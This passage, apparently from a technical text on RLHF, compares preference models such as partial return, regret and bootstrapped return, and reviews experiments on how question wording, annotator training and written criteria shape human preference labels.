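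The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They presented the points as dollars, let people practise driving, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and of 35 more who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

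To compare the readings, the researchers calculated how well each one predicted answers that they had held back while fitting its scale factor. The measure was cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

| Preference model | Loss on held-back answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50 per cent every time | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them very well. A loss of 0.62 roughly corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of 54 per cent, and a loss of 0.57 to 56 per cent. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two readings disagree, so the gap might be different for ordinary clips.

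A more flexible model shows where people departed from both readings. It gave separate weights to the reward within the clip, the value of the end state and the value of the start state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0, and regret to 1, 1 and −1. The weights that best fitted people's answers were 1, 0.94 and −0.53, with a loss of 0.55. People counted the end state's value almost as heavily as the reward, but subtracted only about half of the start state's value. They therefore rated clips that began close to the destination higher than the agent's decisions deserved. This bias cancels out when both clips start in the same state.

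Knox and colleagues then used the answers to learn reward functions and measured how well the resulting policies drove. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With about 180 answers or more, both preference models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies almost always scored slightly higher. With batches of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

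Partial return did this well only after the researchers collected a second batch of clips solely to improve its results, including some that ended at different times. With the first batch alone, it led to policies worse than random driving, while regret did well. The comparison is therefore fairly generous to partial return.

The delivery game results don't show that people judge decisions rather than prospects, though, because the game involved no chance, so regret and change in expected return made identical predictions. The participants had also learned the exact points and could see the whole map. Annotators who have to work out what matters, or who see only part of the situation, may answer differently.

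### What endless answers can leave open

Even if every annotator interpreted the question the same way and answered accordingly, their answers might not contain enough information to learn a suitable reward function. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips would lead the learner to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model sometimes isn't.

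When games can vary in length, adding a positive constant to the reward of every step favours longer games, whereas adding a constant to the return of every game is harmless. Suppose the learner adds 2 points to the reward of every step in the driving game. Two three-move clips both gain 6 points, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does every predicted answer. But an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best policy is to drive around for ever.

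Designers can fix this by including clips in which the game ends early and filling the remaining steps with zeros. An extra 2 points per move then adds more to a clip with three moves than to a clip with one, so it changes the predicted answers. This is why the second batch of clips helped partial return. Designers can also make every game last equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Short clips can also hide the total penalty for a plan. Suppose a vehicle can leave a car park through an exit with a penalty of 4 points or by a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 1 point, for a total of 2, but worse if each step has a penalty of 3, for a total of 6. An annotator who compares single steps by partial return will prefer a step of the detour to the exit in both cases. If she never makes a mistake, her answers will be the same either way, so they can't show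 which route is better.

Risk causes a similar problem. For example, a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 points or win a prize. An annotator who judges outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the risky action loses half a point on average when the prize is 9 and gains half a point when it is 11. Judging by change in expected return has the same weakness, because it also gives the agent credit for luck. An annotator who judges by regret would prefer the safe clip when the prize is 9 and either of the risky clips when it is 11.

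In theory, a project could estimate the size of the prize from how often an annotator makes mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she would choose the safe clip over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize were 9 points and once in 60,000 if it were 11. No real project could measure that difference, because annotators make careless mistakes far more often.

Regret avoids these problems because a clip made up entirely of best actions has zero regret, and no clip can have less. Given every possible comparison, the learner can find the clips that never lose and learn the best actions in each state from them. But this guarantee requires annotators who recognise the best action in every state, which in chess would mean being a perfect player.

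Knox and colleagues also ran a test without people, in which a program generated answers using each formula and the learner interpreted them using the same formula. In one set of runs on 100 random versions of the delivery game, the learner found a near-optimal policy from 30 answers in 83 games with regret and 73 with partial return. With 3,000 answers, it did so in 96 and 91 games. The answers based on regret were modestly more informative.

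### Mistaking judgments of decisions for rewards

Most RLHF algorithms assume that people's preferences reflect partial return, even though people seem to judge something closer to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why these algorithms often succeed anyway.

If annotators judge decisions, the number that the algorithm learns for each step approximates the optimal advantage, not the reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. In the driving game, a move towards the goal gets 0, a move away onto a coin gets −1 and a move away onto an empty square gets −2.

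If the agent treats these numbers as rewards, it still learns the right behaviour, provided they are exact. The highest total it can achieve from any state is 0, and it achieves this only by choosing a best action every time. It may even learn faster than it would from the true rewards. Those are −1 for every ordinary move, in any direction, until it happens to reach the goal, whereas the advantage shows after each move whether that move was right. This could partly explain why the Enduro agent did so well.

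Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish the correct scores from scores that are all 1.5 points too high. With that error, a move towards the goal earns 1.5 points and a move back loses 0.5, so an agent that shuttles back and forth gains a point per round trip and has no reason to reach the goal. If the scores are too low, every step loses points and the agent will try to end the game as soon as possible. This happens to suit the driving game, but it would ruin a task that is supposed to continue, such as patrolling a building.

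Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid games to see how often this matters, using computer-generated answers based on regret. They compared agents that treated the learned scores as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest score in each state. Performance differed in only 75 tests, and in 73 of these a bias towards or against ending the game correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the game moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0, though not all the way.

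If designers know that the answers are about decisions, choosing the action with the highest score is simpler and safer. Treating answers this way also offers another way to understand language-model training, in which the model learns to produce the response with the highest score. The training code is the same whether annotators judge each response by partial return or as a decision, but with partial return, training ignores how the response affects the rest of the conversation. Annotators who judge the response as a decision have already taken those effects into account, so maximising each response's score separately is correct.

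However, advantages are specific to one environment. If someone closes the road to the goal, a score of 0 for driving forward becomes wrong, but the rewards of −1 per move and 50 for the goal remain correct. Designers who want to reuse what the agent has learned therefore need the rewards themselves.

### Annotators who are wrong about the future

Regret also causes problems when annotators misunderstand how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The treasure is to the right, but the annotator mistakenly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If the algorithm uses the true map and models her as knowing it too, it can explain her preference only by inferring that she wants the robot to go left, when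 she actually wants it to reach the treasure.

Their solution is to give the annotator's forecast its own place in the formula. The bootstrapped return of a clip is

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V(s_n)$$

Here *V*(*sₙ*) is the return the annotator expects after the clip, correctly or not. Unlike the change in expected return, this formula doesn't subtract the value of the start state or require the annotator to be able to predict optimal play.

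The algorithm learns *r* and *V* as two functions, which it can separate because *r* counts at every step of a clip and *V* counts only at the end. If the annotator likes clips that end at the left edge but doesn't care whether the robot passes through it earlier, the algorithm can attribute her preference to *V*. It then trains the agent on *r* alone. In chess, an annotator may consistently favour clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen. This preference belongs in *V*, because she values the capture only as a step towards winning.

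Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated annotators on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, although they often gave different answers. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. The test was harder than it had to be, because it left out all pairs of clips with the same end state. *V* cancels out in such pairs, and the algorithm learned faster when it used only these.

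They also worked out what happens when annotators judge by one quantity and the algorithm assumes another. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return still learns suitable rewards from annotators who judge by partial return, because it can set *V* to zero everywhere. But an algorithm that assumes partial return may learn the wrong rewards from annotators who judge by bootstrapped return. If annotators judge by regret and hold false beliefs, none of the three preference models reliably recovers their goals.

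These results assume unlimited data, and the main theorem also requires the annotator to believe that the events in a clip make no difference to the agent's situation in the very long run. A single game of chess that ends permanently in a win or a loss doesn't seem to meet this condition. Bootstrapped return also works around ambiguity rather than reducing it.

### Matching the quantity to the annotator

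Immediate outcomes are the easiest to judge, but they may not show which behavior is better. The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues gives the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is still speeding towards the wall when the clip ends, and the other escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalized and the crash hasn't happened yet. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end, an annotator who has to judge by immediate outcomes will probably count captured pieces, which gives the learner a goal the designers didn't intend.

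Regret makes sense when annotators can recognise good play, even if they couldn't produce it themselves. Many people can tell that a driver took a wrong turn, but far fewer can tell whether a quiet chess move was the best one available. The learner will be trained on annotators' mistakes as if they were correct judgments, which matters most in tasks where designers hope the agent will outperform people. Regret also doesn't measure how good a position is, because a player who defends perfectly in a lost position has zero regret, just like one who finishes off a won game perfectly.

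If the designers want to know whether the agent's situation improved, change in expected return is the natural quantity to ask about. The annotator has to judge two positions and should know whose play to assume, but she doesn't need to know the best action at every step.

In a game without chance, partial return, regret and change in expected return all rank two clips in the same order if both start in the same state and run to the end of the game. Designers then don't need to choose among the three. But in long games, annotators need far more time to compare such clips, and their answers don't show which moves made the difference.

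| Quantity | What the annotator has to do | What the learner finds out | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Add up what happened in the clip | Which events are good or bad in themselves | It leaves out a coming crash or win, and it can reward endless play when games vary in length |
| Change in expected return | Also judge the agent's prospects at the start and end, given a stated policy | Whether the agent's situation improved | It credits luck as well as skill, and it includes the annotator's forecasting errors |
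| Regret | Recognise the best action in each state | Which decisions were good | It turns the annotator's misunderstandings into goals, and it doesn't show whether a position is won or lost |
| Bootstrapped return | Add up what happened and judge the end state by her own expectations | Her goals and her forecasts, separately | It may need many more answers, and its published test used only simulated annotators |

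## Wording the question and training the annotators

Once designers have chosen a quantity, they have to get annotators to judge by it. They can display it next to each clip, train annotators to work it out, or word the question to point to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tested all three in randomised experiments. Training shifted annotators' answers more than rewording did, but it doubled the time annotators needed, and its effect didn't always carry over to a different task.

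### How the experiments worked

Most of the experiments used the delivery game with coins, roadblocks and sheep from the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. Participants learned the scoring by driving the vehicle around small practice maps, each teaching one or two rules. They then compared pairs of clips, each up to three moves long, before taking a quiz on the rules. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group that they tried to steer towards one reading of "better".

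Since everyone had learned the same points, the researchers could calculate which clip was better under each reading and count how often people chose it. As in the 2022 study, they also fitted reward functions to batches of answers, using the formula for the target reading, and counted how often the resulting policies were near-optimal.

| What the researchers changed | Target reading | Control answers that matched the target | Steered answers that matched the target | Learned policies, compared with control |
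|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Trained people in the same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Trained people in another game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Changed only the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
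| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Changed only the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The significance tests for these percentages overstate how confident we can be that new annotators would give similar results. Outside the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, who judged 50 pairs each. The tests treated every answer as separate evidence, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In a group of nine, two people who read the question in an unusual way would account for 100 of the 450 answers.

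### Displaying the quantity

In the display experiment, everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" The 42 people in the control group saw only the clips. Another 39 also saw each clip's score. A third group of 43 saw each clip's regret, which the researchers labelled "opportunity cost", and the two scores used to calculate it: the best possible score from the start, and the best possible score given the moves so far.

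The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but in both groups about three-quarters of the answers matched the displayed quantity, significantly more than in the control group. Part of the gap may arise because these groups saw more pairs in which one clip ended early, which may be easier to judge. Such pairs made up at least two-fifths of the pairs in each of these groups, compared with about a fifth in the control group.

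No real project could copy this design, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward function, and designers who had that function wouldn't need annotators. The experiment does show that people can change how they judge without any change in what they know about the points. But a quarter of the answers didn't match the number, even though it was on the screen.

### Training people in the same game

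Training is something a real project could do. The group that learned to judge by partial return went through these steps:

1. They drove on practice maps while the screen showed their "score so far", and then calculated it for three clips, with feedback.
2. They compared six pairs of clips without guidance.
3. The researchers told them that the better path was the one with the higher score so far, and took them through a detailed example.
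4. They compared six more pairs. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct and why.
5. They learned what to avoid, such as choosing a path because the van might score more later, and compared a last six pairs with feedback.
6. They moved to a new map and compared 50 pairs without feedback, answering the question "which path has the highest score so far?"

The regret group followed the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most that the vehicle could still collect. They didn't have to calculate regret itself. Both clips in a pair started in the same state and the game involved no chance, so the clip with the higher possible final score always had the lower regret. In the earlier driving game example, the detour for coins has a score so far of −1 and could still gain 43, for a total of 42. The direct route has −3 and could still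 gain 49, for a total of 46. Someone trained on partial return should pick the detour, and someone trained on regret should pick the direct route.

With ten people in each group, training raised the share of matching answers by 22 percentage points for partial return and 7 for regret. Both effects were significant. The regret group had less room to improve because the control group already leaned towards regret.

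The experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the wording, because the trained groups also answered different questions from the control group, which saw "Which path do you prefer?" Training might also have helped people understand the game rather than changed how they judged the paths. The researchers replaced anyone who did badly on the quiz or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which removed nine of 19 people from the control group and nine of 19 from the partial return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group, perhaps because working out the best possible score is a good way to learn the rules. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a group that understood the game better should have fitted both formulas better than the other groups did, whereas each trained group fitted only its own target formula best.

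Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the formula better, but the policies learned from those answers were worse. The researchers attributed this largely to the clips. They had generated most of them from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. Without such clips, partial return can't rule out rewards that favour endless driving. When the researchers added 50 pairs in which one vehicle reached the goal early, and had a program supply the answers, partial return produced near-optimal policies more often for every group.

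### Training in one game and judging in another

Designers can't teach annotators the point values of the real task, because nobody has written those values down. They could instead train annotators on a practice game and hope they judge the real task the same way. To test this, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a space game with different point values. There, an ordinary move lost 5 points, a move through an asteroid field lost 15, a gold nugget added 3, and reaching Earth added 50.

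The partial return training carried over to the second game, where 86 per cent of answers matched the target, compared with 60 per cent in the control group. The regret training made no difference. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate the best possible score and then learning a second game wore people out. In a survey afterwards, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 in the partial return group. They also rated their ability to work out the quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0.

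Both differences were significant, but 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so exhaustion is probably not the whole explanation. Doubt about the calculation may matter more. The control group also matched regret 73 per cent of the time without any training, which left less room for improvement.

Oddly, the regret group's answers still produced better policies than the control group's. It's hard to credit the training for this, because it hadn't moved people's answers towards its target. With ten people per group, the difference could also be luck.

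Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by quick intuition instead of arithmetic, since untrained people already tend to judge that way, but they did not test this. The space game was also an easier test than a real project would be, because participants learned its point values before they judged anything.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question costs almost nothing. In this experiment, all three groups had the same preparation and differed only in the question they answered:

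| Target reading | Question |
|---|---|
| None (control) | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

The "immediate outcomes" question raised the share of answers matching partial return from 55 to 65 per cent, about half the effect of training. The "decision-making" question had no significant effect. The regret formula fitted answers to this question very slightly better than it fitted the control group's, but the share of answers matching the formula fell by about one percentage point.

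One likely reason is that the control group already judged largely by the quality of decisions, so people given the new question had little to change. The partial return group had to judge differently and did so only partly. Their answers still depended on whether the vehicle ended up in a better position, which partial return ignores. The wording allows this to some extent, since an annotator could reasonably consider arriving next to the goal a good immediate outcome.

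The researchers chose the wordings by ranking shortlisted candidates and voting. They rejected "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", which seems to exclude future gains more firmly than "immediate outcomes" does. They acknowledge that other phrasings may work better.

The experiment also shows that many people can misunderstand even a simple game. The researchers removed 33 of 60 participants, again for poor quiz results or for preferring a collision with a sheep. They settled for nine people per group because they hadn't found a tenth who passed in the "decision-making" group, and the participant pool might have changed if they had kept looking.

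### When the game involves chance

Regret and change in expected return differ only when chance affects the outcome, so the researchers added tunnels to the delivery game. A vehicle that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble far from the goal but a bad one close to it. Ten people per group answered the control question, the "decision-making" question, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this last question to cover both the reward in the clip and the vehicle's position at the end.

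Neither new question significantly moved answers towards its target. The "start with" question did move them significantly towards regret, which wasn't its target.

The study doesn't explain this, but the phrase has more than one natural reading. Suppose a vehicle near the goal enters a tunnel and by luck comes out right beside the goal. An annotator who takes "start with" to mean "continue from where this one ended" will choose that clip, because the lucky outcome has already happened. If she instead imagines making the journey herself, she may reject the clip because she is judging the decision to enter the tunnel and wouldn't take that risk. A question that designers write to remove one ambiguity can introduce another, and they may not notice unless they compare the answers with more than one formula.

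The study found no wording that reliably works for change in expected return in a game with chance. Training might work better, but all the training experiments used games without chance.

### Annotators who answer in order to teach

Annotators may also ignore the question and answer according to what they want the system to learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers gave 213 people 24 offers each, from $1 to $6 out of $10, and told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

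These people rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but the two groups treated higher offers alike. In another experiment, people did the same when only other participants would meet the AI. Rejecting a $3 offer risked only 15 cents, because the bonus was 5 per cent of the earnings from one random round.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same kind of shift across five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Kool said that people kept up the behaviour after it had stopped serving any purpose. In WashU's account, he also cautioned that the team hadn't asked participants about their motives, and that participants might simply have followed a natural tendency to turn down unfair offers.

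A later experiment fits that explanation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that the AI they were training would later respond to their own proposals. To earn more money, these participants should have accepted low offers, so that the AI would learn to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers took this as a sign of intuition rather than calculation.

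People in these studies were making their own choices about money, not judging clips, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown. But the Atari contractors in 2017 also knew they were teaching an AI, which is a different task from saying which clip has the higher score so far. If designers tell annotators what the answers are for, they should also say that the algorithm needs a judgment of the clip rather than an attempt to teach the AI. Whether annotators would follow that instruction is unknown, and Kool's remark about habit suggests giving it before they start.

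### A procedure for training annotators

These experiments support a fairly simple procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the quantity in everyday words and use the same words in the question. "Score so far" worked well in both games. For a quantity that depends on the future, the instructions should also say whose play to assume.
2. Teach it on cases small enough to calculate, one part at a time. The regret group learned the score so far first, then the possible increase, then the sum.
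3. Let annotators practise with feedback on pairs where the likely readings disagree. If both readings favour the same clip, a correct answer doesn't show which one the annotator used. Feedback should explain the reason even when she was right, and the lesson should name the tempting mistake, as the regret group's did: "do not select the path that merely has the higher score so far".
4. Check comprehension before the real work begins. The researchers ran their quiz at the end, which suits an experiment but would waste a project's money.
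5. Watch for fatigue. Designers can ask annotators how hard it is to concentrate and how sure they are of the quantity, and can put the lessons and the real task on separate days.

Passing the practice round is weak evidence that someone will apply the lesson later. In the partial return group, everyone matched the rule equally often on the last six practice pairs, so their scores couldn't predict who would follow it best later. In the regret group, the correlation between practice results and later answers was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten people. A project would do better to mix a few pairs with known answers into the real work.

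The researchers set pay at $15 an hour and gave trained participants $7.50 and untrained ones $3.75, so training probably added about 15 minutes. At three to five seconds per answer, the 2017 contractors would have given 180 to 300 answers in that time. That is a lot for someone who will label 50 pairs, but very little for someone who will label thousands.

### Does training tell people what to prefer?

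Marking an annotator's preference as incorrect sounds like telling her what to prefer. If designers do that, RLHF may only reproduce the designers' opinions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change how people express a preference, not the underlying reward function. Someone who learns to judge by the score so far learns which coins to count, and doesn't have to change her mind about what a coin is worth. Their survey suggests that people can apply such a rule without endorsing it. In the space game, participants with the partial return training rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.8 out of 7, but followed it in 86 per cent of their answers.

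However, the experiments can't test this reply, because the researchers supplied the reward function. Participants came to the delivery game with no views of their own about what a coin was worth for the training to distort.

In a real task, the reply fails if the practice answers depend on the designers' values. One way to check is to imagine different point values. The lesson "count only what happens in the clip" stays the same whether a coin is worth 1 point or 10. But feedback that a cleaning robot should have worked more slowly to save a plate is correct only under certain trade-offs between time and plates, and an annotator who learns from it learns the designers' trade-off.

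It also fails if the annotator has no settled preference. *Position*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, argues that this is common in the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment. An annotator who has never considered how close a vehicle may pass to a sheep could take her view from the first practice example, in which case the training would have created the preference it was supposed to leave alone.

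Training annotators can leave even a firm preference out of the data. In the example of two cars near a wall, an annotator trained to judge only what happens in the clip will favour the car about to crash. She still hates crashes just as much, but the reward model can learn this only if other clips show the crash itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that training and interfaces affect which parts of a person's reward function an algorithm can detect.

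Designers can keep their own values out of the lessons by using a practice game with invented points. The researchers taught regret this way before the space game, but the training had no measurable effect on how closely people's answers in that game matched regret.

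## Writing the criterion

An annotator can know exactly which quantity to judge and still not know what counts as good in the task. If a robot moves fast and then falls over, she needs to know whether speed or balance matters more. The criterion provides this information, so whoever writes it decides part of the goal.

### What the 2017 instructions settled

Most of the rules that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors prevent one particular disagreement:

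| Instruction | What contractors might otherwise have disagreed about |
|---|---|
| Judge only the events you see in the clip | Whether to count a crash or a success that will probably follow |
| Ignore how the agent got into its situation | Whether an agent with more lives, or on a later level, deserves credit for them |
| Put one aim first and use another only to break ties | How much extra height makes up for lost distance |
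| Treat a clip that starts after the agent's death as average play | Whether a dead agent is worse than one that makes a mistake |
| Play the game for five minutes before starting | What the shapes on the screen are and which events matter |

The second rule addresses a bias that Knox and colleagues measured five years later. People in the delivery game favoured clips that began close to the destination. A contractor who ignores how the agent reached level three won't give a clip credit for starting there.

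The rule about dead agents treats a clip that starts after the agent's death as neutral. Such a clip ranks above one in which an enemy hits the agent and below one in which the agent hits an enemy. Without the rule, some contractors would probably have always ranked the dead agent last, while others would have refused to judge the clip.

Having contractors play the game first gives them knowledge of the game instead of a rule. The researchers explained that it's often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. After five minutes of play, contractors will at least recognise a hit, though playing won't make them agree on how bad it is.

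A few of the robot instructions also specify how to add up what happens during a clip. Reacher is a simulated arm with a green dot that should stay close to a red one. Suppose one arm spends half the clip on the red dot and the other half 10 centimetres away, while another arm stays 5 centimetres away throughout. The instructions favour the second arm, although the average distance is 5 centimetres in both clips and a contractor comparing averages would call it a tie. In effect, large distances count more heavily, as they would if contractors compared average squared distances, which are 50 for the first arm and 25 for the second.

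Christiano and colleagues didn't compare contractors with and without a particular rule, so nobody knows how much each rule helped.

### How the Ant instructions changed the goal

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs. The contractors were told to judge it first on whether it stood upright and second on its speed to the right. The agent trained on their answers did better than agents trained on synthetic answers, which a program generated from the true score. The researchers thought the posture instruction was the reason. The true score also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it didn't help as much. The evidence is thin, because they trained only one agent on human answers, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs.

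If their explanation is right, the instruction did more than restate the score. A contractor who follows it has to prefer a robot that stands still to one that slides on its back, however fast, whereas a score that adds speed and posture could rank them the other way. The researchers presumably knew that standing helps a robot run, and the agent benefited because they included that knowledge in the instruction.

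The racing game Enduro is an even clearer example of how ratings depend on the criterion. In the normal task, contractors were to reward the agent for passing as many cars as possible. In "even mode", the agent was supposed to stay level with the other cars. A clip in which it overtakes five cars is excellent in the normal task and poor in even mode, and an annotator couldn't learn which task the designers want by watching the game.

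The Ant instruction also contains a contradiction. If a robot isn't upright, its centre should be as high as possible, but if neither robot is upright, the faster one should be preferred. If both have fallen over, and one has a higher centre while the other is sliding faster to the right, two careful contractors could choose differently and each quote a sentence in support. One more clause would fix this: "If neither is upright, prefer the higher centre, and use speed only if the heights are about equal."

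### A specification for an invented strategy game

The robots had one or two aims each, but a player in a strategy game has many. Suppose two players, Blue and Red, each hold a town and ten farms. Both can see the whole map, and the game involves no chance. A player who captures the other's town wins at once. If neither has done so after 60 turns, the player with more farms wins.

The agent plays Blue. Annotators compare two clips of five turns each, both starting from the same position, and the designers want to know which clip left Blue better placed. They write this first draft:

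- **Question:** After which clip is Blue more likely to win?
- **Whose play to assume:** Two experienced players of equal strength take over when the clip ends.
- **First priority:** Blue's town is safe.
- **Second priority:** If the town is safe in both clips or in neither, prefer the clip in which Blue has more farms.
- **Tie-break:** If the farms are equal, prefer the clip in which Blue has more soldiers.
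- **Evidence:** Judge by the map at the end of each clip.
- **Answers:** Left, right, tie or "can't tell".

In clip A, Blue marches its army out, loses two farms on the way and stops two turns from Red's undefended town. Red's army is six turns away from both towns, and Blue has left a single guard at home. In clip B, Blue keeps its army at home and captures three farms.

Two annotators can follow the specification and choose different answers. One who works through the priorities chooses B. If she thinks one guard isn't enough, B wins on safety, and if she thinks it is enough, B wins by 13 farms to 8. One who reads the question literally chooses A, because Blue is about to win the game.

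The draft covers threats to Blue's town but not to Red's, it leaves "safe" undefined, and it gives no guidance for cases where the question and the priorities point in different directions. The designers make two changes:

- **New first priority:** If a player can capture the other's town within three turns and the other can't prevent it, treat the game as won by that player.
- **New rule for clashes:** If the priorities seem to give the wrong answer to the question, follow the question and flag the pair.

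Clip A now counts as a win for Blue. The designers then test the repair on clip C, which is the same as A except that Blue's army is four turns from Red's town. Blue still gets there before Red's army can get anywhere, but the capture lies outside the three-turn limit, so the second priority favours clip B again. A limit of four turns would handle this pair, but annotators can't reliably see that far ahead in crowded positions, so their answers would start to differ. Any limit will be wrong for some positions just beyond it. The rule for clashes deals with those that annotators notice, and the flags show the designers where the limit causes problems.

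Such gaps also occur in real projects. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes annotators who had to decide whether an edit changed what a sentence claimed or only how it was worded. Some edits only identified something more precisely, such as adding "a volcano in Sicily" after "Etna". The codebook didn't cover these edits, and one annotator saw a changed claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because this annotator had agreed closely with the others on the main batch.

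### What "helpful" and "harmless" leave open

With language models, designers have often given annotators a criterion of only one or two words. When Anthropic collected its widely used HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what those words meant. It hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting annotators. This probably makes the answers more uniform, but it doesn't show what interpretation the annotators share.

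Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room annotators have. They took pairs of responses from HH's harmlessness data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, along with 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each principle separately, the language model GPT-4o judged which response followed it better, or whether neither did. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

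- **Consensus:** At least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other. The principles leave the annotator no choice.
- **Conflict:** Different principles favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" is better at referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** No principle favours either response, so the annotator can choose freely.

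The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the annotators' choices reveal which principles they put first. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle *c* a weight *w* and fitted the weights so that

$$P(\text{annotators side with } c \text{ over } c')=\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})$$

This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a principle whose weight is one point higher than another's wins 73 per cent of the conflicts between them. In the HH data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty had the highest weights, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech had the lowest, which makes sense for data about harmlessness. But no principle won every conflict, and nobody had told the annotators to use this order.

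The question also affected the order of the principles. The PKU annotators gave a general preference and also said which response was more helpful and which was safer. Their general preferences implied a different order from their helpfulness answers for about 26 per cent of pairs of principles, and from their safety answers for about 32 per cent. This suggests that "better" meant something different from both "more helpful" and "safer", but the gap between the two figures is within the margin of error, so it isn't clear which of the two it was closer to.

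Buyl and colleagues also found that when the principles agreed, human answers went against them in 28.9 per cent of cases in HH and 14 to 20 per cent in PKU. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators had never received the 21 principles, and they may have had good reasons that aren't on the list. GPT-4o's reading of the principles is also only one of those possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the same consensus in 9.3 per cent of HH cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 per cent, so some of the human figure probably reflects disagreement with GPT-4o about what the principles require.

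Giving annotators the list would still leave some room for interpretation, because they would have to decide how to combine the principles. Suppose that politeness and brevity favour response A while honesty favours response B. A majority vote selects A, but putting honesty first selects B. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tests for this by keeping the principles fixed and combining them in several ways, including a majority vote, a priority order and a language model that reads the whole list. The more often these methods select different responses, the more the written principles leave undecided. Designers can run the same check by hand on a few dozen pairs of responses.

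### Splitting a broad criterion into checks

A rubric replaces one broad criterion with a list of smaller ones that annotators can check separately. Suppose someone asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors. If the only criterion is "Is this a helpful answer?", annotators have to decide for themselves what such visitors need. With a rubric, they might instead check whether the tour includes rest breaks and whether the route is accessible, and two annotators are much more likely to agree on those questions.

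In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses from language models and had experts write a rubric for each request. Each rubric contains two to ten yes-or-no questions, usually four to six, each covering a single requirement. The experts didn't see the responses, so they couldn't tailor the questions to the response they preferred. Two experts worked independently on each rubric, then a senior reviewer merged the results and removed anything subjective or ambiguous.

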